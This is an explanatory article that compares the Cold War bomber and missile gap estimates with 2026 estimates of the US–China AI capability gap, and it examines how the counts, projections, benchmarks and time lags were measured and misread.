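# The bomber gap, the missile gap and estimates of the US–China AI gap

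## What a capability gap is and how one is estimated

A capability gap is a difference in strength between two rivals. The term became common in the United States in the 1950s, when officials and newspapers warned first of a "bomber gap" and then of a "missile gap". They believed, wrongly both times, that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more long-range nuclear weapons than the United States. In 2025 and 2026, government bodies, research groups and companies used "gap" for the difference in capability between American and Chinese artificial intelligence (AI).

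Figures for either kind of gap are hard to interpret. In February 1960 the intelligence chief of the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 185 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961, according to a footnote in the State Department's edition of *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid–1964*. The Soviet Union turned out to have four launchers for its first intercontinental missile, all at one complex, according to an October 1963 estimate also published by the State Department. Published figures from 2026 for China's distance behind the United States in AI include about 3 percent, which China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) took from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, and about eight months, which CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured in its own tests. The two AI figures may not conflict,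 because they use different units and concern different Chinese models, tested some months apart.

### Bombers, missiles and the agencies that counted them

The bombers had the range to carry nuclear bombs from the Soviet Union to the United States. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead the same distance in about half an hour. American planners worried more about ICBMs because of that speed. The February 1960 estimate described the ICBM as Soviet leaders' best prospect of hitting American forces before those forces could strike back.

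From 1959, US intelligence measured Soviet missile strength mainly by counting launchers, the sites or structures from which missiles are fired, because a stored missile is not a threat until a crew can fire it. The February 1960 estimate projected that the Soviet Union would have 175 to 270 ICBMs "in inventory" in mid-1961, but 140 to 200 "on launcher". The Air Force's own figures were 250 in inventory and 185 on launcher. A politician could have made the threat look larger or smaller by choosing which figure to cite from the same estimate.

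The document was a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) worked on it with the intelligence staffs of the State Department, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Joint Staff, along with the National Security Agency and the Atomic Energy Commission. The Director of Central Intelligence submitted it, and a board of agency heads concurred. An agency that disagreed could say so in a footnote, and the Air Force's figure of 185 appears in one. That figure, for 1961, falls inside the agreed range of 140 to 200. For mid-1963, however, the Air Force expected 640 Soviet missiles on launchers, while the other agencies expected 350 to 450.

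### Models, benchmarks and the frontier

In this debate, "AI model" nearly always means a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model on data. Training and running a model both require compute, the processing power of large numbers of specialised chips. The most capable models at a given date are called frontier models.

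The leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell access to their best models but do not release the weights, while several leading Chinese developers publish theirs. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run, and reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Because DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, has open weights, CAISI could run it on hardware it chose, whereas American analysts in 1960 could not test a Soviet missile themselves.

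Because of this split, many published figures for "the gap" compare open-weight with closed models, and readers take them for a comparison of China with the United States. The two comparisons overlap a good deal but are not the same. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Chinese, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was about three months ahead of the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, and about three months behind the best closed American model.

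Testers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. The score is usually the share of tasks the model solves. An index combines several benchmarks into one number. When the tasks are public, a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Held-out benchmarks have private tasks to prevent this. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro included its own held-out benchmark, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite command-line tools in another programming language.

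### Four different things called a gap

A gap in present stocks is the difference between the two sides' current arsenals. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Soviet Union had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960. The first American ICBM, the Atlas D, had been operational since September 1959, so the United States was not behind on this measure.

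The missile gap concerned projected stocks. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes it as a comparison between the American ICBM force "as then programmed" and estimates of the force the Soviet Union would have later. The American figure came from a budget plan that Americans could look up, while the Soviet figure was a forecast about a secret programme in a closed country. Officials could believe in a large gap of this kind when neither side had many missiles.

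One could also count a stock in AI, such as each country's chips, but the published figures are mostly differences in test scores. Raschka's comparison gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 points and the leading American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 368. A reader can interpret that 31-point difference only by knowing how the index works and what a model with 31 more points can do. A single index number also hides which tasks each model does better. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat an American model, Claude Opus 4.6, on all three mathematics benchmarks (97 percent to 92 on one of them) but lost to it on PortBench, 44 percent to 60.

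The fourth meaning is a lag in time, which is how long one side took to reach a level of capability after the other had reached it. Raschka measured this by finding the first publicly available closed model to match Kimi's score, which was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier. The gap between one pair of models can therefore be correctly given as 31 points, 8 percent of the leader's score, or three months.

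Converting a score gap into a lag in months also requires knowing how fast the leader is improving. The American frontier rose by those 31 points in about 93 days. If it had been rising at a quarter of that speed, the same gap would have meant a lag of about a year. A score gap can therefore shrink while the lag stays the same, if the leader slows down, so comparing percentage gaps from different years is a poor way to tell how the lag has changed.

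A follower's lag also grows by a day each day until the follower releases a better model, and then drops. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December, although neither Kimi nor the model it had matched had changed. Two people may quote different lags for the same country only because they measured them on different dates.

A missile gap can also be measured as a lag in time. The first Soviet ICBM went on combat duty in January 1960, according to the Arms Control Association, about four months after the first Atlas. The United States therefore led by date of first deployment, even though projections of 1961 stocks put it far behind.

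### Estimates and projections

An estimate in the narrow sense describes what a rival has now, while a projection describes what it will have at some future date. A projection requires everything an estimate does, plus assumptions about the rival's plans and pace. Intelligence officers called both "estimates", which made them easier to confuse.

An estimate of a rival's current forces and a projection of its future forces can differ within one document. In the September 1961 *National Intelligence Estimate* in the State Department's series, the agencies judged that the Soviet ICBM force was small and would stay small for some months, but they projected 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963. By October 1963 they put the operational force at 105 to 120, so the projection did well by their own later count. Projections made later in the decade were too low. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*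 concludes that American forecasts in the 1960s tended to underestimate Soviet forces, and that near-term forecasts were more accurate than those reaching several years ahead. The bomber and missile gaps are therefore weak evidence that projections always exaggerate a rival's strength, and better evidence that projections go wrong by large amounts.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, draws the same line for AI. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier stood where the follower stands today. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. In July 2026, using trend lines fitted to an index by the research group Epoch AI, scaling01 put the backward-looking gap at about six months. The forward-looking one, measured against Mythos Preview, the strong model that Anthropic launched in April 2026, came out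 at about eleven. Most published lags are backward-looking. People often hear "eight months behind" as a statement that China will have today's American models in eight months. That is a projection, and the tests behind the figure do not support it on their own.

Extending a trend line is the easiest way to make a projection, but it can easily mislead. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the shrinking lag between open-weight and closed models on one popular index, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin did not trust the result, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks was almost flat at just under five months. When 3 December arrived, the measured lag was Raschka's 93 days, on a different index from the same testing firm.

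### What any estimate has to settle

An estimator must first choose what to count, and the choice depends on what the estimate is for. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask whether American companies have enough of a lead to slow down. They argue that the useful quantity for this purpose is the gap that would exist if the United States did slow down. Part of China's capability is homegrown, and part derives from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The derived part might grow more slowly if American capability did, so even an accurate estimate of the current lag could be the wrong number for deciding whether to slow down.

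The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* observes that the details of strategic weapons programmes were the most closely held secrets in the Soviet Union, so analysts had the least evidence where they needed it most. For its June 1961 estimate of Soviet missile strength, the CIA (1961) examined test firings, signs of production, areas where launch sites might exist, and statements by Soviet leaders. Most of this was only indirect evidence about launchers. AI analysts are better placed because they can test released models directly, but they face much the same problem with unreleased ones.

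Where evidence is missing, estimators usually rely on assumptions. In February 1960 the agencies calculated how many ICBMs a Soviet planner would need for various purposes and used those numbers to estimate the likely Soviet force. They acknowledged that the result was especially sensitive to their assumptions about the accuracy and reliability of future Soviet missiles and about the American forces those missiles would have to hit. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented because he read Soviet aims differently, not because he claimed to have seen more launchers than anyone else. He believed that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would build accordingly.

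The assumptions behind AI estimates are less dramatic, but they also affect the results. Analysts generally use a model's release date as the date on which its developer reached that level of capability. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached it earlier with private models. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, which is a large part of a three-month lag.

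The last question is who gains from the estimate. The Air Force ran the American bombers and ICBMs, and could cite a large Soviet force as a reason to buy more of both. The Army and Navy competed with it for money. For mid-1961, the Army and Navy estimated 50 Soviet ICBMs on launchers, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200, according to an internal memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). These interests seem to explain the order of the estimates, but they do not explain why even the lowest was more than ten times too high, which points to assumptions that all the agencies shared. Politicians also had a stake. John Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, as a participant recalled twenty years later in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*.

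Estimates of the AI gap also come from interested parties. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, while CAISI put the gap at eight months. DeepSeek wants to win customers, and CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China. These interests do not show that either estimate is wrong, but they are good reasons to look at how the tests were chosen.

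### Three views of the AI gap

People who write about the AI gap take roughly three positions. Some see the warnings about Chinese AI as a repeat of the missile gap. Christopher Mouton, in RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023), listed an "artificial intelligence gap" among present-day worries that share the Cold War habit of treating any shortfall as a threat to survival, though he granted that none of them is absurd. Others hold that China has nearly caught up. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, quote Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap "narrow and fragile". A third group thinks the American lead is larger than it looks and may be growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented CAISI's result this way, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote of a possible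 nine-month gap, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The first position is compatible with either of the others, since someone can think the alarm is overblown whether the gap is small or large. The three groups disagree about what benchmark scores measure, how much an outsider can see of a rival's AI, and whether estimates of the rival drive what governments and companies do or only justify what they had already decided.

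## The bomber gap, 1955 to 1958

The bomber gap began at the 1954 May Day parade in Moscow, where the Soviet air force showed a single four-engine jet bomber sooner than American analysts had expected. American intelligence first called it the Type 37 and later the Bison. It looked similar to the new American B-52, so analysts classed it as a heavy bomber, able to attack the United States and return. Medium bombers such as the Soviet Badger could reach North America only on a one-way trip. In 1954 the agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, according to the CIA in *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*.

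### What observers counted over Moscow

In late April 1955 Western observers in Moscow saw as many as ten Bisons flying in formation during rehearsals for the May Day flypast. A briefing for the National Security Council on 27 April, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *May Day* (1955), concluded that the Soviet programme was well ahead of American estimates, which had put the start of series production in the third quarter of 1955. The observers also saw a large new turboprop bomber, later called the Bear. The briefers could not explain it, because they thought the Soviet Union needed an aerial tanker more than a second heavy bomber. Rain then cancelled the parade. By 5 May, photographs had shown that there were at least 13 Bisons, according to the CIA's *May Day Fly-By Rained Out* (1955).

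The best-known story about the bomber gap comes from the Aviation Day show of July 1955. In the CIA's version, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten Bisons around the reviewing stand in different formations, so that observers thought they had seen at least 20. Other versions differ in the details. Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes ten bombers, Bears and Bisons together, passing the stand six times. In another popular version, ten Bisons flew past and then returned with eight more, for an apparent total of 28.

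Something like this may well have happened, but it did not start the overestimate. The US Air Force was already raising its figures in April, after observers had seen ten aircraft in the air at once, which circling could not have produced. On 26 April 1956 observers counted 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957) ruled out a hoax in that count. It also judged it unlikely that Soviet trickery had inflated the agencies' estimate of existing bombers, because Soviet officials had passed up easy ways to make the number look higher.

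Counting the aircraft in the air together gives only a minimum size for the force, so analysts had to make assumptions to estimate the total. At the 1957 May Day flypast, observers counted ten Bisons and nine Bears, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957). That was fewer than a year earlier, although the force had grown.

### From ten aircraft to several hundred

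The April 1955 briefing gives the Air Force's preliminary calculation. The Air Force reasoned that if observers could see ten Bisons at once, at least 17 must exist. The briefers did not explain the ratio, but analysts normally allowed for aircraft under repair or otherwise unable to fly. Seventeen aircraft by April implied that production had begun in August 1954, about a year earlier than the agencies had thought, and that the total would reach 55 by the end of 1955. The Air Force then assumed that output would climb to 13 aircraft a month by the end of 1957, which brought the total to 247.

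So 192 of the 247 bombers came from assumed production in 1956 and 1957, at an average of eight a month. Extending the peak rate of 13 a month to the middle of 1960 would add 390, for a total of 637. Assuming three a month after 1955 would have given a total of only 127 at the end of 1957, based on the same ten aircraft. The step from ten to 17 was modest, and the photographs soon supported most of it. Nearly all of the error came from the assumed production rate, about which the sighting gave very little information.

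The estimate that the Air Force was replacing proved much more accurate. It had predicted 50 jet heavy bombers in service by mid-1957, and the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (NIE 11-4-57, 1957) reported good evidence that about 50 Bisons were available to operational units on 1 July 1957. The observers in Moscow had correctly learned that production had started early, but it was a mistake to infer that it would also be fast.

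Analysts expected a fast build-up partly because they assumed that Soviet designers would follow the American path, from a copy of the wartime B-29 through larger bombers to mass production of something like the B-52. They also reasoned that a country that wanted to strike American nuclear forces, and did not yet have missiles able to do it, would surely build many bombers. In the foreword to their March 1956 estimate, which the CIA reprints, the agencies admitted that evidence about the future was incomplete and that they had relied on judgements of how Soviet leaders would assess their own requirements. They did warn that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles instead.

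By January 1957 the agencies projected 500 Bisons and 300 Bears in operational units by mid-1960. They believed that Soviet factories had built about 40 of each by July 1956. Four months later, in their study of deception, they acknowledged that the projection rested more on "deduction and argument" than on tangible evidence. They judged that an error in the count of existing bombers would change the 1960 figure only slightly, and that a Soviet hoax therefore could not have misled them far. For the same reason, a better count would do little to correct the projection. The agencies conceded that they could not rule out self-deception.

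### The Senate hearings and the B-52

In 1956 a Senate subcommittee under Stuart Symington, a Democrat who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, held hearings on American airpower. According to Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown*, the Air Force gave the subcommittee reports that Soviet factories were building Bear and Bison bombers faster than Boeing was building B-52s. Boeing was then building about six a month. Shortly before the hearings, Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, had called for raising the B-52 production goal from 17 a month to 20, so the Pentagon had already begun to act on the worry that the hearings spread.

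The evidence the agencies had by the end of 1957 contradicted the Air Force's comparison with Boeing. The agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had built 65 Bisons and about 50 Bears by the middle of that year. If production began in 1954, as the Air Force had calculated, combined output averaged roughly three bombers a month, about half the rate at which Boeing had been building B-52s when the Air Force made the comparison.

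In 1957 Wilson cut the B-52 production goal to 15 a month, below the 17 planned before the scare, and said that American intelligence had overestimated Soviet production. But he also made the cut because an improved B-52 was in testing, and slower production would leave the Air Force with fewer of the old model.

### What the U-2 photographed

The CIA's U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, which flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, gave American analysts their first broad look at Soviet airfields. Between 20 June and 10 July 1956, U-2s made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, including five over the Soviet Union. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers. The photographs showed no Bisons at the nine long-range bomber bases they covered, according to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. The White House used this evidence to refuse Air Force requests for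 more B-52s.

The U-2 pilot Martin Knutson took a more famous photograph. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he recalled flying over an airfield "full of Bison bombers" and thinking he had proved that the bomber gap was real. Analysts later worked out that he had photographed the entire Bison fleet.

Knutson recalled that the American military believed at the time that the Soviet Union had a great many bombers, and the crowded airfield he saw seemed to confirm it. But he would have seen the same thing whether the Soviet Union had many such airfields or only one. Suppose there were 30 bombers on the field, the number usually given, and ten bases in all. The force would be 300 if the other nine bases were equally full, but only 30 if they were empty. Only pictures of the other bases could show how large the force was, which is why pictures of empty bases were so valuable.

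Popular accounts add that analysts multiplied the bombers in Knutson's picture by the number of Soviet bases to get their projections. The agencies' reasoning in 1957 gives little support to this, since they started from aircraft production and then argued about how many other factories might start building the bombers. The date of the flight is also uncertain. Those accounts place it on 9 July 1956, within the period when the CIA found no Bisons at nine bases, while Knutson dated it to 1957. Knutson's picture and the CIA's finding could both be accurate if the crowded airfield was not one of the nine.

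The early flights produced photographs only intermittently. After Soviet protests, no U-2 crossed Soviet territory between 10 July and 20 November 1956. In December, three Air Force RB-57D bombers photographed Vladivostok. The Soviet government protested again, and President Eisenhower banned all reconnaissance flights over communist countries, according to the CIA's history of the U-2 (1992). He allowed limited overflights again in May 1957, mainly because he wanted information on Soviet missiles.

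Secrecy also slowed the correction. In November 1956 the CIA began giving out new Bison production figures based on the photographs, but it could not reveal its source. Some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get more money, or that the White House had ordered lower ones to save money. They could not check either suspicion. Many CIA analysts could not check the figures either, because the agency restricted access to U-2 pictures and kept information from them out of its publications.

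### How the estimates came down

In May 1957 Sherman Kent, head of the CIA's Office of National Estimates, compared the latest evidence with the previous August's projection. The agencies had expected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in operational units by mid-1957, but the evidence now pointed to 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, according to the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957). Kent agreed that this cast doubt on the projection of 800 heavy bombers for 1960, but advised against correcting it immediately because several more months of evidence might show what force the Soviet Union was building. The projection therefore stood for another six months.

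NIE 11-4-57 replaced it in November and estimated that the Soviets had 90 to 150 heavy bombers and tankers in mid-1957. The agencies had good evidence for the lower figure, about 50 Bisons and 40 Bears. The upper figure allowed for 90 Bisons and 60 Bears, which would have required a second Bison factory, and the agencies had almost no evidence of one. Later accounts often say the estimate forecast 150 to 250 heavy bombers by 1958, which is correct, and over 600 by the mid-1960s, which is not in its table. The table stops in mid-1962, and the top of its range is 600.

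| Estimate | 1957 | 1958 | 1960 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-4-56 (August 1956) | about 220 | – | – | – |
| SNIE 11-6-57 (January 1957) | – | – | 800 | – |
| NIE 11-4-57 (November 1957) | 90–150 | 150–250 | 400–600 | 400–600 |
| NIE 11-4-58 (December 1958) | – | 100–125 | 100–200 | 200–300 |

*Soviet heavy bombers projected in successive US estimates; the last two include tankers. Dashes mark years for which no figure appears here. An SNIE is a special estimate on a single question.*

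The November 1957 projection was lower but still required a sharp increase in Soviet production. To go from 90 aircraft in mid-1957 to even 400 in mid-1960, Soviet factories would have had to deliver almost nine a month. The agencies thought output was low most likely because Soviet planners had chosen a modest programme, since heavy bombers were expensive and better weapons would soon be available. This explanation was close to the truth, but the agencies continued to project a large build-up.

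The intelligence chiefs of the Army and the Joint Staff objected that even the lower figures assumed an increase in production that nobody had observed. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought the estimate was too low. He expected all of the projected aircraft to be bombers, with as many as 500 tankers in addition by 1961. The CIA's *Validity Study and Post Mortem on NIE 11-4-57* (1958) named the size of the heavy bomber force as the main point of dispute. It also found that the 1956 estimate had been too low on jet medium bombers. Soviet factories had been building many aircraft, but most were Badgers, which were medium bombers.

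Kent reviewed the projection again in April 1958. Evidence from the factories suggested that the Bison programme was winding down, and he concluded that the projection should be lowered. The Air Force was not convinced. In May it named three cities where production might be taking place, Kuybyshev, Kazan and Irkutsk, and asked for photographs of them. No U-2 had yet photographed those sites, so the evidence could not rule out production there, though little supported it. In December 1959 a U-2 with a British pilot photographed the Kuybyshev factory, and the pictures showed no sign of the missing bombers.

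The agencies had made the large cut a year before that flight, in NIE 11-4-58. John Eisenhower, the president's son and aide, compared the new figures with the old ones for the White House in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The estimate for 1960 had fallen from 400–600 bombers to 100–200 because the agencies now believed that the Soviet Union had decided against a rapid build-up with its existing models. According to the CIA's *Soviet Aircraft Production* (1959), the National Security Council heard in June 1959 that heavy bomber production remained very low.

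The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in total by the CIA's count, though other counts go as high as about 125. It kept about 100 Bears in service with its long-range air force. The Bison was also less capable than the agencies had thought. In 1955 they estimated that it could reach the American West and Midwest and return without refuelling. By 1959 they believed that only a modified version, of which about 12 were in service, could make the round trip to most American targets, and that it would have to refuel once.

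By the time the bomber figures came down, officials were more worried about missiles. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* describes this worry taking hold even as evidence was disproving the bomber gap. In NIE 11-4-58, the agencies cut the bomber projection but judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in its inventory by 1962, and possibly by 1961. Their explanation for the missing bombers, that Soviet planners were waiting for better weapons, made a large missile force more plausible.

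## The missile gap: how the estimates went wrong

On 26 August 1957 TASS, the Soviet news agency, announced that the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM. American analysts dated the flight to 21 August and traced it to Tyuratam, a new test range in Kazakhstan from which rockets flew about 3,500 nautical miles to the Kamchatka peninsula. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, from the same range on 4 October, and a second satellite about six times as heavy on 3 November.

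In December the US intelligence agencies assessed these events in a special estimate, SNIE 11-10-57 (CIA, *The Soviet ICBM Program*, 1957). They knew of four launches from Tyuratam. Two had carried satellites, and the Joint Staff's intelligence officer believed that the other two had mainly been trials for the satellites. The agencies still judged that the missile had an "extremely high priority" and was perhaps on a "crash" basis. They expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototypes ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It could then have 100 ICBMs about a year after the prototypes, and 500 two or at most three years after them. *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, a CIA summary, puts the date for the 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

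### Where the number 500 came from

The agencies wanted to know whether the Soviet economy could support a large missile force, so they worked out the cost of a 500-missile force. One version, with 50 trains of 110 to 120 cars and ten missiles on each train, would cost about $2.5 billion. Another, with 50 underground sites, would cost about $3.5 billion. Production would have to peak at about 40 missiles a month. The agencies concluded that any version was well within Soviet means. They also wrote that they had "selected arbitrarily" the figures of 500 missiles and 50 sites, and that they had no evidence of a Soviet plan to build such a force.

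The CIA also circulated the estimate's conclusions without the discussion. Someone who read only the conclusions would have learned that 500 was an arbitrary definition of a "substantial" force, but not that the agencies had no evidence that the Soviet Union was planning one.

The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces the number to an earlier estimate of bombers. He says Air Force intelligence had expected about 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s and, when they failed to appear, kept the number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". The dates fit his account, and the November 1957 projection was for 400 to 600 bombers. But the same round number could easily have come up twice by chance, and the agencies said they picked it for convenience.

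The figure soon spread outside the government. Late in 1957 the Gaither committee, a government-appointed panel of outside experts, warned of a coming year of maximum danger. Kaplan explained at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum's panel discussion, *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, that the fear was of a surprise attack in which Soviet missiles could destroy most American nuclear forces before they could strike back.

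### Fewer tests than expected

In December 1957 the agencies expected Soviet test firings to build up to three or four a month, but by the following summer the CIA had counted six ICBM tests in all. In August 1958 the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958) replaced the December estimate. John Eisenhower compared the 1957 and 1958 figures for the White House and noted that the agencies now thought Soviet progress had been slower than they had estimated. The agencies nevertheless kept their forecasts of ten operational missiles for 1959 and 500 for 1961 or 1962.

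In August 1959 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, asked a panel of missile engineers and programme managers, led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, to look at the evidence again. The panel had last met in November 1958, after ten Soviet tests, and had expected 20 to 30 more by July 1959, but there had been only 15. The panel therefore dropped the idea that the Soviets were running a crash programme and called their pace "deliberate", according to a classified history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird also reprint.

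The panel judged the missile's engineering well. It correctly estimated the missile's weight at about 500,000 pounds and its warhead's at 6,000, but it put the thrust at 750,000 pounds when the true figure was a million. Analysts could work out these figures from radar and from the signals that Soviet missiles transmitted in flight. The panel had much less evidence about how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. It thought there would be no more than 400 to 500, possibly by late 1962. The slow testing had changed its view of the schedule, but it was still thinking of a force of about 500.

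### One factory or two

The range of 140 to 200 missiles on launchers for mid-1961 comes from NIE 11-8-59, the estimate of February 1960 that the State Department later published. The agencies derived each end of the range from a different assumption about production, rather than from a margin of error around a measured quantity. For 140, they assumed that one large assembly plant was already operating and would build up to 15 missiles a month, while construction crews built up to nine launchers a month. For 200, they added a second plant, which would begin deliveries six to nine months after the first. They did not allow for serious delays, although they noted that programmes of this kind usually had them.

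Parkinson and Potter later compared the projections with the number of launchers that the Soviet Union turned out to have had.

| | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Agreed projection | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force footnote | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

*Soviet ICBMs on launchers as projected in NIE 11-8-59, beside the actual number of launchers, which the CIA established later in the 1960s.*

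The agreed range for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The Soviet Union had four launchers, which crews would have finished in about two weeks at the peak rate the agencies had assumed. The range for mid-1963 was only four to five times too high, because the Soviet Union had deployed many more missiles by then, but the overestimate had grown from at most 196 launchers to at least 259.

Six months later the agencies could no longer agree on a range. NIE 11-8-60, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, set out three illustrative Soviet programmes that would give 400 launchers (programme A), 700 (B) or 200 (C) by mid-1963. Dulles chose A, the Air Force chose B, and the Army and Navy chose C. The State Department and the Joint Staff expected something between A and B. Parkinson and Potter counted 36 dissenting footnotes.

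The agencies also admitted that they could not identify any operational launch site apart from the test range, or any troops training to fire ICBMs. They had based the estimate partly on "argument and analysis deduced from more general considerations", such as Soviet military doctrine and how Soviet factories usually operated. They had described their bomber projection in much the same words in 1957.

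### Secrecy and the missing launch sites

Foreigners could not travel in most of the Soviet Union, and for most of the 1950s Western intelligence services had no agents with access to the missile programme. Gene Poteat, a retired CIA officer who worked on the U-2, said at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library that the agency had no case officers in the country at the time. U-2 aircraft photographed the two main test centres but missed most of the areas where the Soviet Union might have deployed missiles. President Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, and they ended for good after Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960.

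That spring an interagency working group reviewed about 95 suspected ICBM sites. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam. It classed four as possible and twelve as undetermined, and judged the rest doubtful or ruled them out. One of the four possible sites, Plesetsk in northern Russia, turned out to be an ICBM complex.

The Air Force argued that the other agencies were failing to find the missiles. Roland Inlow, who headed the CIA's guided missiles branch, had reason to doubt this. He used American contractors' figures on what it took to deploy missiles in the United States to calculate that a Soviet force of 500 would need a great many factories and perhaps half a million construction workers. The U-2 could have missed individual sites, but it was harder to believe that an effort on that scale had left no trace.

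Secrecy explains why the agencies were uncertain, but not why their estimates were all too high. If they had simply not known, their range for mid-1961 should have included very low numbers as well as high ones, but it started at 140 launchers. To exclude ten or twenty, they had to believe something about the Soviet programme that their evidence did not show.

### Khrushchev's claims

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was partly responsible for that belief. On 5 February 1959 he declared that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He had made similar boasts before, but this one got the attention of Dulles and the White House. In June, Inlow and his colleague Edward Proctor wrote a paper on Soviet missile statements for the head of CIA analysis. Parkinson and Potter write that Inlow and Proctor accepted as fact that mass production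 had begun.

Analysts had some grounds for believing Khrushchev's false claim that the Soviet Union was mass-producing missiles. In 1957 the agencies had observed that Soviet announcements of this kind were usually based on real achievements, and the ICBM test that TASS announced had taken place. Analysts also could not observe the factories to check the claim.

The historian Timothy Naftali, who has worked on Soviet records from the period, described the reason for the bluff to an audience at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided the Soviet Union was spending too much on its armed forces and too little on consumers. He chose to cut conventional forces and rely on strategic missiles, which would take years to build. Until they were ready, the Soviet Union would be behind, and he feared the United States would take advantage if it knew.

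John Prados, another historian on the panel, added that Soviet intelligence had recruited William Whalen, an American officer who worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff and had access to the National Intelligence Estimates. If those estimates reached Khrushchev, he could have known how large the Americans already believed the Soviet force was, which would have made bluffing safer. Prados did not cite any boast that Khrushchev had based on them.

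The deception probably did more to confirm the high figures than to create them, because the agencies had already estimated 500 missiles fourteen months before Khrushchev announced mass production.

### Continued tests of a missile that few units received

The agencies' best evidence was that Soviet crews kept testing the same missile, which Americans called the SS-6. The Hyland panel saw no sign of a successor, so its members did not doubt that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 widely. Parkinson and Potter regard this assumption as the main flaw in NIE 11-8-59. The agencies did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to limit the SS-6 to a handful of launchers.

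The SS-6 was a good rocket, and the Soviet Union went on using it to launch spacecraft, but it was impractical as a weapon because its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long and each launch site needed an enormous amount of equipment. Soviet designers were also working on two smaller ICBMs, the SS-7 and SS-8, and the SS-7 used storable fuel. When analysts later saw early signs of preparations for the new missiles, many mistook these signs for evidence of a large SS-6 deployment.

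At the time, one question before the Hyland panel was whether many of the supposed ICBM tests were really for developing space rockets. The agencies also already thought that disappointment with the Bison and the Bear had helped turn Soviet planners against a large bomber force, and the same reasoning would have suggested a small SS-6 force.

### What the Soviet Union could build and what it meant to build

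The estimates of 1957 and 1958 mostly described what the Soviet Union could do if it tried. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the new Secretary of Defense, told a House committee that there was no missile gap and that the intelligence agencies now looked at what the Soviet Union intended to do. A year earlier his predecessor, Neil McElroy, had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

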